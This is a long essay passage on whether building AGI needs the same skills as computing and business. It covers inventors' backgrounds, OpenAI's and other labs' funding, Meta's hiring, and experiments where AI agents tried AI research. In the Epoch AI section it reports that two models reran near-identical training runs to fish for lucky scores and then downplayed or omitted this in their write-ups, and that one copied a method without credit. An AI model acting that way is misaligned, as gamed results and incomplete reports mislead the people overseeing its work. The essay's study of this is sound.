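Physics had more influence on the scaling laws. Kaplan, the first author, had been a theoretical physicist. He and his colleagues found that a model's error follows a power law, a kind of curve that physicists often look for. On this curve, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same proportion. However, a group at the Chinese company Baidu under the computer scientist Joel Hestness had reported similar curves in 2017, so a physicist's training can't have been necessary to find them. DeepMind's researchers thought that the OpenAI team had misjudged how to divide a computing budget, partly because it hadn't adjusted its training schedule to the length of each run. That adjustment is a detail of machine learning practice rather than physics.

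Ouyang's background in psychology may have been useful for InstructGPT, because the method relies on people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. But the idea of training on human preferences was older. Christiano, who had studied mathematics and theoretical computer science, was first author on an influential 2017 paper about it. Fletcher and Khan, however, name John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as its main architect. Informed people can disagree about who deserves credit even for a famous method, so any count of inventors' degrees will be approximate.

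Several of these people had done extremely well in mathematics or programming competitions. Christiano and Shazeer both won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Shazeer with a perfect score in 1994. Jakub Pachocki, who worked on ChatGPT and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, won Google's annual programming contest in 2012. We would expect this if building AGI takes the same abilities as other computing work, but at a higher level. But laboratories recruit medallists deliberately, and plenty of medallists have gone into finance or pure mathematics, so a few examples can't show that medals predict discoveries.

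The table also has no comparison group. Thousands of forgotten machine learning papers have authors with the same sorts of degrees, so a computing degree doesn't explain the Transformer's success. The papers in the table do show that contributors came from more than one field, and that those from outside computing learned a great deal of computing before they made their contributions.

People who work on alignment have similar training. One interviewer found that all eleven AI safety researchers he or she spoke to had studied science, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science or mathematics, and nearly all had at least begun a doctorate. Their interests were more distinctive, since all of them knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, where people had been discussing the dangers of AI for years. Eleven people chosen by one interviewer are not a representative sample.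 People who think safe AGI needs different thinking can also reply that nobody has solved alignment yet, so current researchers may have the wrong training.

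## What business skill contributed at companies that set out to build AGI

Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that a corporation had put a creationist in charge of its AGI project, but he thought highly of executives in general. In *Competent Elites* (2008), an essay he posted just before that complaint, he recalls growing up believing that bosses rose through charm and flattery and that venture capitalists were fools in suits. Then he met the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. At a talk, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had argued that defences against harmful nanotechnology could work like an immune system. Yudkowsky was queuing to object when Jurvetson, ahead of him, made a better objection, which was that natural viruses face a trade-off between how much harm they do and how easily they spread, and that pandemics grow as people become more connected.

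Yudkowsky later went to a gathering where about half the guests ran something, usually a technology company. He found that they followed difficult subjects faster than most people, made fewer mistakes and were more willing to accept suggestions. He guessed that executives have a rare ability to get a job done with nobody above them to catch their errors. But he called his sample extremely biased, because he had only been to gatherings whose organisers would invite someone like him.

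Some readers thought Yudkowsky had mistaken charisma for intelligence. One said that part of a chief executive's job is to seem clever and inspiring, and suggested judging executives by what they had produced. Yudkowsky's own example of Rodney Brooks shows how hard it is to tell the two qualities apart. He rated Brooks very highly after hearing him speak, although he disliked Brooks's theories of AI and couldn't say what had impressed him. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, another reader asked about all the clever people whose hedge funds had failed. A third, who went to a yearly meeting of about 40 people chosen for intelligence and integrity, had found that such qualities did not predict very well how effective someone would be outside their usual setting.

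Suppose Yudkowsky was right about executives. Their success might be a sign of general ability, in which case famous founders should also be good at AI research, or at least at judging it, and their laboratories should do well. Or business skill might itself be necessary for building AGI, because somebody has to raise the money and hire the staff. Excellent researchers should then get stuck without it, and it shouldn't matter whether the person who supplies it understands the research.

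### How money became a technical input

Emails from OpenAI's early years are useful evidence on both possibilities. OpenAI (2024) published some of them during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and was OpenAI's biggest early donor. OpenAI presumably chose emails that helped its case.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised how long AI researchers were taking to "figure out concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever replied that solving this would leave other problems, such as transferring what a system had learned to new tasks. He thought nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He believed that such ideas come from very able people and that large computer clusters matter less.

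By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about the computers, and he now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time, but not one large experiment quickly. This advantage was modest enough that a university could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to spread one training run over hundreds of chips, so an experiment 100 times bigger took about the same time.

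A month later he explained why running experiments for longer was no substitute for a bigger cluster. He said breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and can't improve them step by step. If experiments can last only about ten days, a laboratory can make them bigger only by doing more computation per second, which requires buying or renting more chips.

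OpenAI had 600 graphics chips at the time, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 chips, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

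OpenAI was then a nonprofit. Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million, according to another post by OpenAI (2024), and Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless". The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Its rivals often belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses, so they didn't have to pay market rates for computers, as Fortune (2019) noted. Both sides of the lawsuit agree that the founders worried in 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI. OpenAI quotes Musk's own court filing on this point.

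The founders decided to create a company, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever, two of the most accomplished technical people in the field, wrote to him and Altman. They said they understood "technical execution" but didn't know how decisions about the company's structure would play out, so by their own account they lacked a skill the project needed. They told Altman that he had always had a good answer when they were stuck, but that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment.

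Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had underestimated the scientific problem in 2016, but he was roughly right about the cost. This suggests that judging how much money a project needs is a separate skill from judging how hard its science is.

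In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July. Even after that, Altman told a conference in the autumn that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019). In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

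Sutskever's estimate now looks small. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Stan (2026) cites in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include salaries and the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with his hardware estimate.

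Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing are larger still, at roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. The company is betting that sales will keep growing, and a wrong forecast could be as damaging as a failed training run.

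Arranging deals to finance AI chips takes skills that have little to do with algorithms. Epoch AI describes one deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which lowers the interest rate.

### Seven companies compared

The companies trying to build AGI have had different kinds of founders and very different amounts of money, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. The table relies partly on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs on models from different developers.

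| Company | Who started it | Resources | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, an investor, with Brockman, Sutskever, Musk and others (2015) | Spent $34 billion in 2025 | In the top two in mid-November |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, a game designer and neuroscientist, with two others (2010) | Google's profits, data centres and chips | First in late October, third in mid-November |
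| Anthropic | Seven people from OpenAI, mostly researchers (2021) | Raised $141 billion | In the top two in mid-November |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund (2023) | The fund's profits, but limited access to advanced chips | 13th in June |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who set up a new AI laboratory in 2025 | Advertising profits | Well behind the leaders in November |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Musk (2023) | Musk's fortune and later SpaceX | Tied for third among US companies in August |
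| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, with other researchers (2025) | $2 billion in its first funding round | Four co-founders had left by August |

With only seven companies, we can't separate the effect of business skill from the effects of starting early, being in China or owning a chip business. The table also omits companies that have dropped out. Inflection AI's founders included a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-founder of LinkedIn, and it raised about $1.5 billion, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

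The rankings are also unstable. When Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) appeared on 5 August, Meta and SpaceXAI were tied for third place among US laboratories, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google was behind all four. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third. Hassabis's background was the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain these changes in Google's position.

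Anthropic and Thinking Machines are the most comparable pair, because senior people from OpenAI started both. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that all seven of its founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, the largest first funding round Silicon Valley had seen. Two co-founders and another founding employee returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

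Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, give several possible reasons for the departures. New laboratories can't match the cash big companies pay, their shares are riskier, and they may struggle to get enough chips. Some staff had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product, but a former OpenAI researcher said the startup had since dealt with this and thought most of the departures were about money. In August, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, had left. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health, and soon afterwards The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

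Murati's team had plenty of research talent, so its difficulties suggest that a laboratory also needs a way to pay and keep its staff. But Anthropic had an easier start. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, when no rival was offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and it had years to build a product before the cost of entering the field rose.

Anthropic also shows that researchers can learn business or find a colleague who knows it. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist, while his sister Daniela, the company's president, had worked at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's valuation was lower, at $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential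 IPO*, even though Altman had far more investing experience than Amodei. Hassabis's business record before DeepMind was mixed, since his games company closed in 2005.

One of Anthropic's advantages was its choice of product. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI's models had always done best in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies use. Anthropic's coding tools had pulled ahead among customers. From about mid-2025, OpenAI collected new training data and built practice environments with interruptions and untidy code. So a judgment about what customers needed changed how OpenAI trained its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $787 million to more than $11.5 billion in a year. That revenue helps to explain why, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still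 had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

DeepSeek hardly had to persuade investors, because it was backed by Liang's hedge fund. The fund used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the restrictions, not money. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower cost. In MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a June copy of the scores, DeepSeek's best model was 13th with 51.5 points, against 61.4 for the leader. Models from three other Chinese companies scored higher, so the chip shortage can't fully explain DeepSeek's position.

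Musk is the strongest counterexample to the idea that business success is a sign of the ability to build AGI. Few people have a better record of running technology companies, and xAI quickly built Colossus, one of the largest clusters of AI chips in the world. Yet according to inter.capital, Anthropic now pays $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus and its successor, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Musk would probably not have rented the chips to Anthropic if his own researchers could have used them to overtake it.

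Business skill seems necessary but not sufficient. Every leading company had someone who could raise or supply tens of billions of dollars, and researchers without such a person had trouble. But Musk and Zuckerberg were behind Amodei and Hassabis despite having more money and better business records. The evidence that business skill is necessary is also somewhat circular, because if the only known way to build a leading model is expensive, every leading company will have money. A cheaper method, like the one Byrnes expects, could make fundraising much less important.

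### What Meta's recruitment bought

Meta is the best test of whether money can buy the other ingredients. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory to build superintelligence. Wang was known for building a company, not for research. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Kahn and Goldman mention reported packages of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Such reports often come from rivals or unnamed people, and the largest packages normally pay out over several years.

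At first Meta's models improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave the company 51 points in July, up from 43 in April. The leading model in July had 60. In August Meta had 54 and the leader 61. By 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 had 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Musk's Grok 4.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis then moved to a harder version of the index. Its *Muse Spark 1.3* page later gave the same model 37 points, below a median of 44 for comparable models. The model hadn't got worse. Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, so the fall from 61 to 37 isn't evidence about Meta's progress.

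On the new version, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 that month. The 21-point gap may overstate how far behind Meta was, because Artificial Analysis had not tested the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

Meta did much better with cheap models. Muse Ember scored 36 at a cost of $0.14 per task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.41 for the same score, and one of DeepSeek's smaller models scored 33 for $0.60. Muse Wonder scored eight points higher than Ember but cost about 50 times as much per task. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promotes Ember for AI agents' repetitive work. Ember's main weakness was knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of facts, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them.

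About a year and a half after the recruitment drive began, Meta had one of the best cheap models and a flagship well behind the leaders. We don't know how it would have done without the recruits, and it might have fallen much further behind. The improvement between April and September suggests they brought useful knowledge with them. This fits the same-skill view, since people who had learned to build leading models elsewhere could do similar work at Meta.

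Outsiders to a field usually find it hard to hire well, but Meta mostly avoided the problem by choosing people whom other laboratories had already tested. Turning them into a team was harder. Several of the expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, and Axios points out that research depends on trust and on knowledge built by working together. A researcher who moves to a new company leaves behind the data, the software and the colleagues who knew why the last experiment failed. Carmack, who worked at Meta until December 2022, had complained to Dallas Innovates that the company spent large parts of its budget badly. He was talking about virtual reality, but his complaint shows that a company with plenty of money can still organise people poorly.

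Losing star researchers isn't always a disaster. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer. In the summer of 2026 he left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic. A few months later Google took first place on the index with a model that both men may have contributed to before they left, so it is too early to know how much their departures hurt the company. Axios reports that Amodei worries about people joining Anthropic for the money, which suggests that even a company that gains from these moves sees a risk in them.

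### Whether products distract from AGI

Carmack thinks business opportunities can distract a company from building AGI. He told Dallas Innovates that a company working towards AGI keeps passing "off-ramps", valuable products that it could make with what it already understands. He worries that a billion-dollar opportunity will tempt everyone to stop looking further ahead. He turned down an invitation from Brendan Iribe, his former partner at Oculus, to start a company that would use AI to make content for games, even though he thought the company would almost certainly be worth a billion dollars.

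Carmack compared AGI and the games company as bets. He thought AGI would be worth trillions and that he might have "a couple percent chance" of building it. Two percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, or 20 times the value of the games company. He admitted that most people shouldn't reason this way, since they would probably end up with nothing. He could do it because he was already rich. An investor with stakes in many companies can also afford such bets, but an ordinary founder or employee usually can't.

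OpenAI has moved in the direction Carmack feared. In 2019 it said it would focus entirely on new technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return for investors. It now earns most of its revenue from business customers. In February 2026 it began showing ads in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort, as Landymore recounts.

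Customers also compete with researchers for computers. Kahn and Goldman report that established laboratories often complain of having too few chips to do speculative research, train new models and serve customers at the same time. New laboratories have few customers, so they can use most of their chips for research, if they can get enough. Brockman told Kantrowitz in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to fully supply even its two most important applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, partly because it used a different kind of model from the main GPT series. The company continued research on Sora, but for robotics.

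Brockman said that OpenAI might be missing something by concentrating on the GPT series, but argued that text models would lead to AGI and that developers now need to see how people use these models in order to improve them. Anthropic's plans bring business and research even closer together. Mowshowitz reads its business plan as centered on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and thinks the company believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

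Commercial pressure hasn't stopped progress so far. The models that proved famous theorems in 2026 came from companies with many paying customers, while Carmack's company, which had no near-term products, had mainly produced a robot that plays Atari games. Thinking Machines had trouble partly because its staff did not know what they were supposed to sell. But if AGI needs a method that looks unpromising for years and has no customers, the largest companies have good commercial reasons to neglect it, and their success with language models strengthens those reasons.

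## What happens when AI systems that code well attempt AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded "entirely through AI systems".

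If skill at coding is enough to advance AI, AI systems that code well should also do good AI research when given a question, computers and time. If they can write and run all the necessary programs but still make little progress, research must take something else. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes, for the sake of argument, that much AI research is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* were less sure, and thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

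### Matching a recent invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each model had to think of a new method for the later stages of training, program it, run experiments and beat a strong existing method.

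Neither model had seen the human invention, called SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, the only feedback a model gets may be whether its attempt passed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO as a way to learn from richer feedback, such as an error message. The model makes an attempt, then recalculates the probability of each piece of that attempt with the feedback added to its input. Training moves the original probabilities towards the recalculated ones. For example, if the model gave a faulty line a 60% chance at first but only a 5% chance with the error message added, training makes it less likely to write that line next time.

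On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only improvements the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. The models' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

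Owen and Bye also tried two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Even when given the paper's text, Fable 5 didn't match the original score.

A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work. Bugs in training systems often go unnoticed, as Brockman warned, so a researcher who sees a bad result has to decide whether the idea or the code is wrong. Fable 5.1 may have given up on a good idea because of a bug in its own implementation.

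The experiment had no human comparison group, which makes the failures harder to interpret. SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. If capable human teams with the same budget matched SDPO one time in twenty, two such teams would both fail about 90% of the time.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) questions that didn't come with a score to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether a language model's "personality" can be divided into traits that developers can adjust separately by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model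 that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics chips, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections.

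The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

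The agents also started with reasonable ideas, which the graders found similar to their own early approaches. They went wrong when deciding what to do with the results. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal from inside the model could improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. If one in ten possible signals worked, six chosen at random would all fail 53% of the time. The agent had also tested its ideas mostly on data it had artificially altered.

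The personality agent made nearly the opposite mistake. It had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some encouraging results from the first and ignored the other two.

Both agents could ask for criticism from outside AI reviewing tools and from a second AI system that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of review, the second system never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, including that six failed signals didn't rule out every other signal. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started over with a new approach. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, it moved on to a "narrower and less interesting" one. The second system never saw a good paper, so we can't tell whether it had better judgment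 than the agents or would have rejected anything.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another bad review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. Sol spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did better by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, but it still contributed nothing new.

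These agents were more honest than the ones in Epoch AI's experiment. They dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Dishonesty therefore doesn't explain why both sets of agents failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have held Fable 5 back in Epoch AI's experiment.

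### Coding and research taste

Many of the agents' failures came from a lack of research taste. They could propose and run experiments, but they misjudged how much evidence they needed before dropping an idea, which criticisms were fatal and when to start again. The researchers disagree about whether to call this poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a habit of getting locked into one approach. Some other failures had little to do with taste. For example, both agents exceeded the conference's page limit because they lost track of their instructions during a long task.

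Forecasters often treat coding and research taste separately. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has one milestone for a "superhuman coder", which does the programming for AI research, and a later one for a "superhuman AI researcher", which can also decide what to try. They guessed that the coder would speed up the search for better AI methods by a factor of about five, and the researcher by a factor of about 25.

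Taste matters so much in these forecasts because experiments use scarce chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and two of them lead to improvements. Programmers who write code ten times faster can prepare more experiments, but the laboratory can still run only 100, so it still gets two improvements. If its researchers choose better experiments and four succeed, it gets twice as many. Faster coding helps more when chips sit idle while programmers finish their code.

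Clark is confident that AI will keep getting much better at engineering. In a later comment at Import AI, he said there was little evidence that AI could supply the rare insights that change how a field thinks. He expects large changes even if it can't, because companies could still do much more with fewer people.

If AI systems that code well lack research taste, that is evidence that programming skill isn't enough to advance AI. It is weaker evidence against the broader view that building AGI takes the same skills as computer science and business, because computer science also includes experimental research.

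### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures seem hard to reconcile with these failures, but they measure the quantity of code. Claude wrote over 90% of the code and helped raise the amount each engineer produced per day in the third quarter of 2026 to more than 45 times its 2024 level. People who can get programs with almost no effort will ask for many that they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

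Kwa, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has considered how a bottleneck outside coding would limit the benefit of faster coding. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each discovery needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all their time on the other work and make at most twice as many discoveries, which would need only twice as much code. If these assumptions are roughly right, most of a 45-fold increase in code must be worth much less than the code people wrote before.

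Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is more relevant. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how it tracks this, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did.

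The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, whose staff had rated more than sixty kinds of AI research task from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of the work from general instructions under human supervision, and at level 5 it does the work with no human involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone.

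Claude was rating Claude, which is an obvious weakness. The percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. A laboratory could hand many routine tasks to AI and still keep the few decisions that matter most, such as which model to train next. A system can also lead a task from start to finish without having chosen it.

METR tried to find out whether all this help was producing better models faster. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories'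 models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

If the pace has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power as well as better methods, and computing power was not growing any faster than before. So the methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

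rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the rate without more computing power for experiments takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This agreement carries less weight because METR (2026) had concluded in May that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

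METR's finding supports an important part of the same-skill view. Much of what had been slowing Anthropic down seems to have been work a very good programmer could do, with people supplying the research taste. If taste were already a severe bottleneck, more programming help should have made little difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

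But Anthropic's staff use unreleased models that may be better at research than the ones in the two experiments. METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it may not show whether progress is accelerating elsewhere.

### Problems that a computer can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and how well it does on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped lead the study of the two conference papers, so their view isn't independent support for its findings.

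Plenty of evidence shows rapid progress on verifiable tasks. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight. Participants could tell whether a suggestion had helped by timing the program, which required little research taste.

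The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Showing growth would require giving similar open-ended questions to older and newer models, but Kirgis and colleagues have published results from only one period. In November, Kapoor and colleagues were still planning to repeat the study with better models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

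Some recent results suggest that the newest models are better at recovering from failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models could take notes but didn't improve at a complicated board game even after 30 attempts. In Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improved substantially over ten games. Learning from a bad game resembles what the research agents couldn't do, though a game has a score to learn from. Models still struggle with ordinary professional work: when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

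The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the best evidence that AI first solves the hard problems whose solutions can be reliably checked. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, but it couldn't match SDPO, one training method among many. So how hard people find a problem is evidently a poor guide to whether AI can solve it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and worked with Claude for weeks, while the agents in Epoch AI's experiment worked alone. Companies also announce the problems their systems solve but rarely say how many they tried.

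Epoch AI's task had a score too, so being able to check an answer isn't always enough. The program that checks mathematical proofs returns the same result every time and costs little to run. A training run is slow and expensive, and a good score may be due to luck. If each run took 50 hours of chip time, the 3,000 hours in Epoch AI's experiment would allow only 60 runs. With so few runs, the researcher's choice of experiments matters much more.

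Developers may be able to train research taste as they have trained coding. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognised good research could provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that such a reviewer exists, and a model might learn to get high scores from it without doing better research. But if the method worked, it would show that a system can acquire research taste by practising with good feedback, as people acquire many ordinary skills.

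### Whether the same gap exists in people

The main objection to using these experiments is that abilities that are separate in an AI can still be correlated in people. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, while children who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at the rest of mathematics too. So the experiments show that coding and research make different demands, but not that a good human programmer is likely to be a bad researcher.

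People and models also learn to code differently. A person usually becomes an excellent programmer by working on projects for years, which requires deciding what to build, when to abandon it and whether a strange result is a mistake. A model gets much of its practice on problems that someone else chose and a program can grade. It could therefore become an excellent programmer with much less practice at making the decisions that the research agents got wrong.

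Some of those agents' mistakes would surprise us in any competent adult. A human programmer with seven hours left and more than half of the money unspent would probably not stop work just after another bad review. People are more likely to make the mistake of rejecting an idea after one small test, and many research students probably learn to avoid it from their supervisors. Mistakes like stopping early are little help in deciding whom a laboratory should hire, but the tendency to reject ideas too quickly suggests that some programmers would need training in research.
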